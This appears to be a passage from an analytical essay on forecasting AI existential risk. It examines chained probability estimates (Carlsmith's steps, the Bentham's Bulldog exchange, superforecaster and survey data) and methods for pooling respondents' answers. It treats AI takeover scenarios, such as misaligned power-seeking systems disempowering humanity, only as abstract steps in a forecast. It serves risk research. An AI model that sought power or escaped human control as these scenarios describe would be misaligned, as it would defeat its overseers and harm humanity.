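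He also argued that some claims really do need many things to happen, however anyone words them. His example was being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. In his view, a good list of steps reflects how many separate conditions an argument has, and makes any shared cause its own step. If Trump's talent as a campaigner decides whether he passes every stage, the forecaster should ask about that talent directly. Carlsmith thought the AI argument had at least two separate parts, AI arriving and everyone dying as a result. He thought three steps was close to the minimum.

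Soares accepted that arguments differ in this way, but still thought that survival required more conditions than catastrophe. Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report supported this view, arguing that humanity is safe only once no developer anywhere will deploy a system that could disempower it. Carlsmith's steps may instead lead readers to picture one system or one group of systems. With many developers, a step could be close to certain, but respondents might avoid saying so for fear of sounding overconfident.

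Arguments for near-certain doom may also depend on how many steps they list. A pessimist might say that two dozen things will change when AI systems become powerful enough to overpower people, and that developers must deal with every change correctly at the first attempt. If they have a 95% chance of succeeding at each, multiplying the chances gives humanity a 29% chance of survival. That estimate is too low if one solution deals with several of the changes. Image generators, for example, learned hands, birds, composition and colour through the same training. Treating each of these as a separate problem would have wrongly suggested that no one could build an image generator that people enjoy.

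The pessimist can fairly reply that early image generators made grotesque pictures, and that developers improved them over many attempts because a bad picture hurts nobody. The analogy therefore supports the view that the problems are related, but not that developers will solve them at the first try. How many attempts developers will get depends on AI itself and can't be determined from either list.

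Carlsmith's estimate stayed near 5% when he halved the number of steps to three. If middling answers had determined his totals, the estimate should have risen about eightfold. This would be strong evidence against Soares if different people had answered the two versions, but Carlsmith answered both and was trying to be consistent, so the comparison is as weak a test as his positive version. A survey could test this properly by giving each respondent one version at random.

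### Whether chains run low as a rule

Some critics argue that chained estimates will nearly always be too low, because the steps are more closely connected than respondents realise. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually will probably think both that engineers can fix alignment problems as they appear and that society can contain a failure. Learning that alignment had proved hard should make that person doubt that progress will be gradual, and so doubt that society can contain a failure. A respondent who merely supposes that alignment proved hard may keep her belief in gradual progress, and so remain too confident about containment.

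Soares argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so a world that reached the fourth step would be very close to the fifth. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his fifth answer to reflect a stronger connection between the two steps.

Another argument is that forecasters usually rate the steps towards AI catastrophe because somebody else considers catastrophe likely, so each step that happens is evidence for that person's view of the world. The forecaster does not share this view and may not understand it well enough to reason from it. An investor who loses money betting against three companies on three successive days should hesitate on the fourth, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated. Carlsmith found this kind of link between steps more plausible than a physical one. He saw little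 connection between how hard alignment is and how well civilisation responds, but thought several steps could all depend on whether Yudkowsky is right in general.

The theory of logical induction, which studies idealised reasoners, contains a formal version of this argument. If a simple procedure produces a series of statements, the reasoner's probability for the next statement, given that all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100% as the series grows. The theorem describes the limit of an endless series, so it does not establish how much a reasoner should raise its probability after four or five steps.

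These arguments explain why conditional probabilities should often rise along a chain, but they do not measure how far real respondents' estimates fall short. Nobody has assembled a good enough record of chained forecasts with known outcomes to show a general bias. To refute a low total, a critic has to identify a step that the catastrophe does not need, or an answer that fails to take the earlier steps into account. Counting the factors is not enough, because the chain rule is true.

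Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer defended a long chain of steps on these grounds in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour. Their forecast concerns the arrival of such AI, not catastrophe, but it raises the same problem of method.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
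|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
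| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |
| Total | 0.4% |

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer maintained that every event was necessary and that each probability assumed the earlier events had occurred. The claim that every event is necessary depends heavily on their definition, which requires AI to do nearly all physical work. AI could not do that without cheap robots, but it could still transform the economy or endanger people.

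The forecasters' conditioning is easier to criticise. If chip production has grown enough by 2043, then no war has prevented it, so the later probability of avoiding derailment by war should be close to 100%. Their figure of 70% makes sense only if the estimate for chips assumed no such war, in which case they reversed the order of those steps. This ambiguity matters because the five derailment steps together reduce the total by 62%.

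AI agents have advanced quickly since these estimates were made and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the low figures for algorithms and learning look too pessimistic. But raising both to 100% increases the total only from 0.4% to 1.7%, and raising the figure for running costs to 100% as well brings it to 10%. Better software would not raise the total further because of the other seven steps, so the disagreement is now about robots, chips and the events that could derail progress.

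### The exchange over a five-stage estimate

In 2026 Harms argued with Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, about the 2.6% estimate mentioned earlier. In a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger had listed five things that might prevent catastrophe and given a figure for each, assuming that everything above it on the list had failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Probability that it does | Probability that it fails |
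|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, arguing that each figure was explicitly conditional. The blogger added that Silver's stages were different, because if Trump passed three of them, he would very probably pass the rest. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages can be sound, but replied that saying "this is conditional" does not make a figure conditional.

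Harms's best evidence was the blogger's own list of reasons for optimism at the third stage, which comes after ordinary training has failed. The list included steering AI systems with reinforcement learning and training them in many environments, but these are ordinary training methods, so the blogger had counted the same evidence twice. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The overall estimate stays the same, because the chance that both stages fail is 30% × 30%, or 9%. But 91% is a much bolder claim than 70% and invites more scrutiny.

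Harms also objected to the blogger's appeal to "the outside view on each step", meaning a general judgement that ignores the details of the case. He imagined someone dividing the next century into years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, because 99% feels reasonable for a year like 2093. That person would put the chance of extinction over the century at 63%. Careless division into steps can therefore make catastrophe look likely as well as unlikely.

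Harms then divided one of the blogger's stages into five steps. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, that gives 33%, compared with the blogger's 60%. Harms had borrowed the calculation from the review he was criticising, and it is open to the same objection, since a public frightened enough to unite and win might well be frightened enough to pass a ban.

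Changes of this size raise the blogger's estimate from 2.6% to 8.7% if sophisticated methods have a 40% chance of working once ordinary training has failed, and a shutdown has a 33% chance of succeeding. The estimate reaches 10% if an AI that has got past every earlier safeguard also has only a 5% chance of being unable to defeat humanity. That matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which Harms had suggested as a more reasonable position.

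The claim that middling answers lowered the total is less convincing. Three of the five probabilities of failure are below 50%, so shrinkage towards 50% would have raised those three. Under the previous section's model with k = 0.5, correcting all five answers would cut the total from 2.6% to 0.7%. Harms's argument about conditioning is much stronger.

In the discussion of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a commenter objected that Harms had read the blogger too literally. Harms had criticized RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people's ratings guide a model's training, but the blogger had probably used the term for ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms accepted this and amended his post. The correction weakens his criticism of the second stage but not his complaint about double counting, because if the second stage covers all ordinary methods, even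 more of the reasons listed at the third stage have already failed.

Harms recommended two stages instead of five: people might not build superintelligent AI, and if they do, it might turn out fine. This avoids double counting between the safeguards. But the second stage requires a respondent to judge alignment, shutdown and AI's ability to win all at once, which brings back the difficulties of a direct estimate.

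### Routes outside the chain

Harms also objected that the five stages left out some routes to disaster. People could deliberately use an obedient AI to do something terrible, a single hostile system could defeat many friendly ones, or humanity could lose control gradually through economic competition. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated an 8% risk from misuse and similar dangers, so the 2.6% was not an estimate of all the risk from AI.

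The total probability of an outcome has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with every step) + P(catastrophe with at least one step missing)

If the last step in a chain is the catastrophe itself, multiplying the step probabilities gives only the probability that the catastrophe happens through that chain. Other routes can only add to the total, so a correct product is a lower bound. A respondent's product can still exceed the true total if they overestimated the steps.

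A chain that treats an optional step as necessary leaves out a large part of the risk, because catastrophe can happen without that step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that strong incentives exist, and that catastrophe has a 40% chance with them and a 20% chance without them. A chain that treats incentives as necessary gives 20%, but the full probability is 30%, because there is also a 10% chance that the incentives are absent and catastrophe happens anyway.

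With five yes-or-no steps before the outcome, there are 32 combinations of steps happening or not, and the chain covers only one. Most of the others could hardly end in catastrophe, so omitting them matters less than it may seem. Carlsmith argued that almost any story of AI catastrophe includes capable systems, enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. The most plausible exceptions, he thought, were worlds with weak incentives and worlds where alignment is easy but people fail anyway. He did not think such cases made up more than half of the risk. Soares gave more weight to accidental deployment and to strange ways in which one condition or another could fail.

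An analyst can make any list complete by adding "some other route", but this does not show how probable the other routes are. The experiment with the car suggests that people underestimate the probability of such a category when the list omits something important. Carlsmith's addition of one or two percentage points for routes outside his chain is an estimate for this kind of category. It could be right, but a person who has spent months thinking in six steps will find it hard to notice what those steps leave out.

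## What three sets of AI-risk estimates show

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the respondents to Froolow's survey, and a team of superforecasters have all answered questions based on Carlsmith's steps. If fifty-fifty responses were common, 50% should appear more often than other round numbers. If respondents under-conditioned, the product of their step estimates should differ from direct estimates of the same outcome. This is harder to check because most people in these groups calculated their totals by multiplying.

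### Carlsmith's reviewers

Carlsmith's employer asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review a draft of his report and give their own probabilities. The table shows ten of the twelve sets that the reviewers agreed to publish. The other two do not fit its format because Nate Soares merged several steps, and an anonymous computer scientist skipped one step and gave most of the rest only as limits, such as "far below 1%".

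| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
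| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

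Seven of the 59 answers are exactly 50%. Eight are 80% and seven are 90%, so 50% was not unusually popular for a round number. It was more common than nearby answers, though, with only two answers of 40%, one of 55%, and none of 45% or 60%. At least two of the 50% answers came with reasons. The engineer gave 50% for strong incentives and thought demand for machine learning might slow down. Aschenbrenner gave 50% for the last step and thought AI systems that escaped correction might turn out to have better values than humans.

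Even if all seven answers were fifty-fifty responses, they could not have lowered the totals by much. Tarsney gave two of them. If both should have been 100%, his total would rise from 3.5% to 14%, a small change compared with the differences between reviewers. Thorstad's total is more than three million times smaller than Kokotajlo's, and most of that gap comes from two very low answers. Thorstad's other four answers multiply to 4.4%.

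Carlsmith's own numbers may have influenced the reviewers more than the middle of the scale did. Nine of the 59 answers repeat the figure he gave for the same step, including four answers of 80% for incentives. The reviewers' medians match his for the first two steps, at 65% and 80%, and their median for the fourth is 64%, compared with his 65%. The reviewers could see his figures, so some of this could be anchoring. It could also be agreement, because people who accept an argument often accept the numbers attached to it.

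At least one reviewer, the engineer, clearly distinguished a step's own probability from what would follow if it happened. The engineer gave a trillion-dollar failure only a 10% chance, expecting warnings and feedback to prevent it, but gave disempowerment a 90% chance if the failure happened anyway. A reviewer who was still picturing today's world would have had no reason to give such a high second estimate. The other sets are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who gave a modest probability at the fifth step may not have fully assumed that the earlier steps had happened, or may have judged that people could still regain control.

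Nine of the ten reviewers' totals match the product of their steps apart from rounding, so these reviewers evidently multiplied, and their totals do not provide a separate check. The tenth reviewer, Kokotajlo, gave a total of 65%, although his answers multiply to 44%, and he had his own worries about the multiple-stage fallacy. He gave the first step 77%, so the other five would have to multiply to 84% to produce his total, but his answers to them multiply to 57%.

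Kokotajlo may have rated those steps too low, or his total may include routes outside the chain. Lifland estimated 30% for Carlsmith's chain and roughly 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, a difference of five to ten points. Outside routes of that size would explain at most half of Kokotajlo's 21-point gap. But Kokotajlo is only one person, and his total, rather than his step estimates, could be wrong.

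### Froolow's survey

Froolow ran his survey for an essay contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that could change its estimates of AI risk. Forty-two people from online communities interested in the subject took part, and 14 described themselves as full or marginal experts. They had to assume that AI had been invented, and the survey set no deadline for a catastrophe. They also gave a direct estimate of the chance that an out-of-control AI would cause one.

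*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives averages for the whole group and for the experts. The last column of the table shows the averages for the other 28 people, calculated from those figures on the assumption that everyone answered every question.

| Step, supposing the steps above it | All 42 | 14 experts | Other 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AI systems | 97.2% | 95.1% | 98% |
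| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% | 71% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 59% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 85% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 46% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 85% |
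| Chained total | 18.7% | 29.6% | 14% |
| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% | 17% |

Froolow acknowledged several faults in his survey. He forgot to tell respondents whether to assume that no other catastrophe would come first. Only some did, which he thought made the answers slightly too high on average. Respondents also understood "alignment" differently. Seven expected AI to arrive only after 2070, outside the period the contest asked about, though he found no significant difference between their answers and the rest.

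The survey also gave people no way to enter a range, and some told Froolow that their beliefs had two peaks. Someone who thinks a step's probability is either 10% or 90%, and cannot tell which, should answer 50%, so a considered answer can look like a default one. Froolow plotted the individual answers for the fifth step, and his smoothed curve through them peaks at about 60%. Smoothing can flatten a narrow spike at 50%, but the plot does not support the idea that most people simply chose the middle.

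Both direct estimates are higher than the chained totals. The gap looks small partly because of how Froolow averaged the answers. He confirmed in the comments on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that he used the geometric mean of odds, which averages people's log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. He then multiplied the averages for the steps, instead of multiplying each person's answers and averaging the products.

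These two procedures give different results. Suppose one person answers 90% to both steps of a two-step chain and another answers 10% to both. The average for each step is 50%, so the chained total is 25%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, and the geometric mean of odds for those is 17%. Even if both people's direct estimates matched the products of their steps exactly, the direct figure would be eight points lower than the chained one.

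The difference always runs this way. If x₁ to xₙ are the log-odds of the steps, then

log-odds of the product = −log[(1 + e^−x₁) × … × (1 + e^−xₙ) − 1]

This function is concave, so its value at the average of several people's answers is at least the average of its values for each person. Perfectly consistent respondents would therefore have produced a direct figure of 18.7% or less. The actual figure was 23.2%, so the typical respondent's direct estimate must have been higher than the product of her estimates for the steps. In odds, it was at least 1.3 times as high for the whole group and at least 1.5 times as high for the experts. Froolow changed answers of 100% to 99% and 0% to 1% so that he could convert them to odds, which may have added a little to the gap. His headline figure of 1.6% comes from randomly mixing different people's answers, so it cannot show whether any one person was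 consistent.

Bias in the steps could explain this result, as a critic of chained estimates would expect, but so could a difference in what the questions count. The direct question includes catastrophes in which one of the steps doesn't happen. Carlsmith thought such routes added one or two percentage points to his 5%, an increase of a fifth to two-fifths. The same proportional increase would raise Froolow's chained total to 22–26% and the experts' to 36–41%. That would explain both published gaps, though perhaps not the larger underlying ones. Shrinkage in the direct estimates could account for some of the rest.

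The comparison between experts and others is a better test of shrinkage. The others were closer to 50% at five of the six steps, as one would expect if people who know less shrink their answers more. But people who were less worried would also have given lower answers, and at most of these steps a lower answer is closer to 50%. The direct estimates help to separate these explanations. Stronger shrinkage would have pulled the others' direct estimate up towards 50%, but it was 17%, much further from 50% than the experts' 39%. A difference in worry therefore explains the pattern better.

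### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's questions to superforecasters under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. Twenty-one of them, ten with expertise in AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the final medians.

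| Step | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| 4 | 64% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 57% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6 | 90% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 9.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of the totals people gave | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1% |

The median estimate of total risk can be higher or lower than the product of the median estimates for each step, even when everyone multiplies correctly. In May 2023 the median total was about five times the product, which on its own looks like evidence that multiplying step estimates gives too low a total. In 2022 the median total was only a third of the product, and for the reviewers it was less than a third.

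The product of the median answers can be higher or lower than the median of each person's product. If three people answer a two-step chain with 80% and 80%, 80% and 10%, and 10% and 80%, the median for each step is 80%, and the medians multiply to 64%. The three products are 64%, 8% and 8%, so their median is 8%. If the answers are instead 20% and 20%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 90%, the medians multiply to 4%, but the median product is 18%. The difference depends on whether the same people gave the high answers at each step, so the gap between 0.2% and 1% does not measure anyone's inconsistency.

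Individual answers are more informative. In the 2022 round, 17 of the 21 superforecasters gave a single figure for every step and for the total. For 13 of them, the total equals the product of the steps, apart from rounding. Three gave a higher total than their steps imply, and one gave a lower one.

| Forecaster | Answers to the six steps (%) | Product | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% |
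| AI expert 9 | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16% | 12% |

Experts 4 and 9 each gave the same figure for the total as for the fifth step. They may have ignored the condition in the fifth question and given the overall chance of disempowerment, but this doesn't fit the rest of their answers. Expert 9's first four answers multiply to 27%, so an overall chance of 15% would imply a conditional probability of 55% at the fifth step. But both experts thought disempowerment would probably not be an existential catastrophe, so their totals should have been much lower than their figures for disempowerment. Expert 4's first four answers also multiply to only 2.4%, so a 5% chance of disempowerment would have to include routes outside those four steps.

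Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave them a significantly different answer from estimating the total directly and, if so, in which direction. The question began by explaining the multiple-stage fallacy, so respondents could tell which answer the critics expected. It also came at the end of the survey, when anyone who had already multiplied the steps could no longer give an independent direct estimate.

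There is little sign that superforecasters used 50% to mean "no idea". Excluding one forecaster who gave two sets of answers, which Carlsmith averaged, 10 of 117 numerical answers were exactly 50%, as many as were exactly 20%. Four of the ten were for the third step, which Carlsmith also found hard to think about. Seven came from the forecasters without AI expertise, who gave slightly more than half of the answers.

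The superforecasters also gave extreme answers more often than the reviewers did. Of the same 117 answers, 37 were at most 5% or at least 95%, compared with 8 of the reviewers' 59. This does not fit Jenner's prediction, but he was writing about a different survey, and forecasters with practice in using the whole scale are the people least likely to answer as he predicted.

The superforecasters' answers to the fourth and fifth steps raise more doubt about their conditioning. Seven of them put the chance of a trillion-dollar AI failure below 10%. To estimate the chance of disempowerment after such a failure, they had to suppose that they had been wrong about something important. One gave 2% for the failure and 50% for disempowerment after it, and another gave about 0.05% and 29%. The other five gave disempowerment 5% or less. The median for all seven was 1%, compared with 17.5% for the 14 forecasters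 who had thought the failure more likely. The five may have stayed more confident in human control than they should have after supposing such a failure. Or they may have agreed with Carlsmith that a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the loss of all control, and given that point more weight than he did.

Two other forecasts come closer to direct estimates. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six medians, although the deadline is 130 years later. In the separate Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters gave AI a median 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Extinction is a narrower outcome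 than Carlsmith's, but the deadline is 30 years later, so it is unclear whether this estimate should be higher or lower than the chained figure.

The Harvard survey of March 2026 asked only about the whole outcome, and the five-stage estimate by Bentham's Bulldog comes from one person, so neither of these more recent exercises adds another group of chained answers.

### What events since 2022 can settle

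Events up to late 2026 bear mostly on the first two steps. Companies now compete to build and sell capable AI agents, which is strong evidence for the second step. The agents' progress also makes the lowest estimates for the first step look too low, including those from the four reviewers and superforecasters who gave 10% or less. However, nobody is responsible for declaring when a system meets Carlsmith's definition of APS. The deadline for the fourth step is 2070, and no AI failure has yet caused close to a trillion dollars of damage.

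Even two clear results would be weak evidence of how well calibrated the respondents are. Suppose a respondent's evidence supports 90% at every step, but she shrinks her answers to 75%. Each step that happens is 1.2 times as likely at 90% as at 75%, so two such steps favour the correct figure by only 1.44 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, an analyst would typically need about forty independent steps. Asking more people doesn't help, because they all forecast the same events. If the first step happens, that is only one test of their judgement, even if thirty people gave it a high probability.

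The groups also disagree more about the later steps than the early ones. Carlsmith's total of 5.1% is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' final medians. If the first two steps happen, his remaining four answers multiply to 9.9% and theirs to 0.29%, so the ratio grows to 34. The superforecasters would gain credit for having rated both steps as more likely than he did, but the disagreement about the later steps would remain.

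*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's study of concerned experts and sceptics, found something similar. One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or about one percentage point out of twenty. The participants had searched for questions that would change their minds. Nobody chose Carlsmith's early steps for that purpose, so there is no reason to expect them to close more of the gap.

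### A test that would separate the errors

A survey could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning people to different versions of the question. One group would give a direct estimate, another would estimate the probability of each of six steps, and a third would do the same with the argument divided into three steps. The direct question would have to define the outcome as all six steps happening by the deadline, so that it doesn't include routes the other versions exclude. Respondents would see only their own version and none of Carlsmith's figures.

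If people's answers were consistent across versions, the three groups would have the same spread of totals apart from chance. The analyst would multiply each person's answers together before comparing the groups, which avoids the problem with Froolow's averages and with medians. A lower total in the six-step group would show that splitting the question lowers people's answers, but not that the lower answers are wrong, because the direct group could be overestimating.

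Separating the two errors requires further random assignment within the chained groups. To measure shrinkage, researchers could pair a nearly certain step with a nearly impossible one. Respondents who shrink their answers toward the middle would rate the first too low and the second too high, while those who are merely optimistic about AI would rate both too low. Researchers could also have half of the respondents type their answers and half use a printed scale, then ask everyone who answered 50 whether they meant even chances or had no idea.

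A survey could measure under-conditioning by splitting respondents into three groups. The first would answer the question about the fifth step with no condition attached. The second would read the usual sentence telling them to suppose that the earlier steps hold. The third would first write down what else would probably be true in that world. If the usual sentence hardly changed answers but the writing task changed them a lot, most people who read only the sentence must have been under-conditioning. Respondents should write the description themselves, since a vivid one from the survey's author could persuade them of more than the steps imply.

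Even this design tests whether estimates are consistent, not whether they are accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would need many short chains of possible AI developments that would be settled within a year or so. For each chain, they could ask one random group to suppose that the first event had happened and estimate the probability of the next. Once the first event had happened, they could ask another random group for the same estimate. The interval between the two surveys should be short, because other news could also affect the second group's answers. With enough chains, researchers could compare the estimates with the outcomes to see whether either group's were too low.

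A test for a difference between direct and chained estimates would need many more people than any of the three groups had, because the totals vary so much. Leaving out Thorstad, the natural logarithms of the other nine reviewers' totals have a standard deviation of 1.7. With that much variation, a survey would need about 100 people giving each kind of estimate to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference at the 5% significance level. If respondents varied as much as all ten reviewers did, it would need nearly 600 for each kind.

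## Combining the answers of many respondents

A survey of several hundred people produces several hundred totals, and an analyst who wants a single figure has to combine them, which statisticians call pooling. The choice of pooling method can change the result as much as the response errors do. Froolow got four totals from the same 42 people. His direct estimate was 23.2%, his chained estimate was 18.7%, and two different averages of one simulation were 9.65% and 1.6%.

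### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean adds up everyone's probabilities and divides by the number of people. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds, which Froolow used for his survey's averages, multiplies people's odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back to a probability.

If three people give an event probabilities of 1%, 20% and 60%, their odds are 1/99, 1/4 and 3/2, which multiply to 1/264. The cube root of that product gives combined odds of about 1/6.4, or a probability of 13%. The table compares the three rules, first on these answers and then with one answer changed at a time.

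| Three answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 60% | 27% | 20% | 3% |
| 1%, 20%, 99% | 40% | 20% | 39% |

The median stays at 20% throughout. A few answers can't move it much, whether they are careless or well informed. When the lowest answer drops a hundredfold, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of four. The geometric mean's sensitivity is an advantage if the person who wrote 0.01% has inside information, and a drawback if she was careless. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else wrote.

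### Arguments for each rule

The arithmetic mean gives the correct probability when exactly one of the answers is right and each is equally likely to be that one. Suppose a ticket pays $500 if some event happens, and one expert gives the event a 10% chance while another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, so the ticket is worth about $25. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which would make the ticket worth only $5. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the ticket is still worth about $25, because the first expert may be right. Under the geometric mean, it would be worth half a cent.

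The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. For example, two people give a claim probabilities of 20% and 50%, and then both see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The geometric mean of odds gives 67% in either order. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, pooling first gives 68% and updating first gives 65%.

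The reply is that the evidence should also change how much the analyst trusts each person. The person who said 50% had more reason to expect this evidence, so her updated answer deserves more weight. If the analyst weights each person's answer by how strongly that person expected the evidence, the arithmetic mean gives 68% in either order.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean, using the example of two experts who give a claim probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. With two possible outcomes, both methods give probabilities that add up to 100%, but with three, the geometric mean of odds may not. If one person gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. An analyst can instead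 take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 100%, but the third outcome then gets 15%, although both people gave it 10%.

Philosophers and economists have studied these rules by asking which conditions each one satisfies. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling, the family that includes the arithmetic mean, may be justified as a way to give everyone a say, but not as a way to get closer to the truth. For getting closer to the truth, they favour geometric pooling when people share the same information, and multiplying their probabilities when each has private information. The ticket example is a different problem, because the buyer is choosing between two rival experts and doesn't expect both to have part of the answer.

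Averaging respondents' answers can fail to combine their private information. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the king wins. The first two players each see that they don't have the king, so each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Together their answers prove that the third player has the king, but any average of them is 50%.

*Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, also covers imprecise probabilities, which can represent a group's opinion as a range instead of a single number. For the three people in the first table, that range could run from 1% to 60%. It would show how much they disagree, but a funder would still have to decide how much to spend.

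The geometric mean of odds has a slightly better forecasting record than the arithmetic mean or the median. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both. On 847 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduced the error of all three rules by more than the difference between them.

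Part of this advantage may come from the forecasters' caution. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the arithmetic mean, which helps when individual forecasts are too close to 50%. An analyst could get a similar benefit by moving the arithmetic mean further from 50%. The records also provide little evidence about pooling answers that differ by a factor of a million, as some AI-risk estimates do.

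### Pooling before or after multiplying

With chained estimates, the order of pooling and multiplying also matters, as it did for Froolow's averages. Suppose 80% of respondents give 95% at each of six steps, and the other 20% always write 50%. Averaging first gives 86% at each step, which multiplies to 40% over the six steps. Multiplying each person's answers first gives 74% for the first group and 1.6% for the second, an average of 59% across all respondents.

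| Pooling rule | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply for each person, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40% | 59% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 58% | 50% |
| Median | 74% | 74% |

The gap between 40% and 59% arises because averaging each step separately loses track of who gave which answers. For two steps, the relation is:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

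The covariance measures how much people who give high answers at one step also tend to give high answers at the other. In the example, it is 3.2 percentage points for the first two steps, and the gap grows as the analyst adds more steps.

An analyst who averages each step separately under-conditions, even if every respondent conditioned perfectly. Once the first step has happened, respondents who gave it 95% look more reliable than those who gave it 50%, so their answers to the second step should count for more. If the analyst weights each respondent by the probability they gave to all the earlier steps happening, the pooled answer rises from 86% at the first step to 90% at the second and 95% at the sixth. The pooled answers for all the steps multiply to 59%, which equals the average of the respondents' own totals.

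The best total depends on what the 50s mean. If they are considered judgements, 59% is the group's average view. If they are fifty-fifty responses, they contain no information about the steps, and 74% is better. The median gives 74% without anyone having to decide what the 50s mean, but only because a minority of respondents wrote 50. If 60% of the group had written 50, the median total would be 1.6%.

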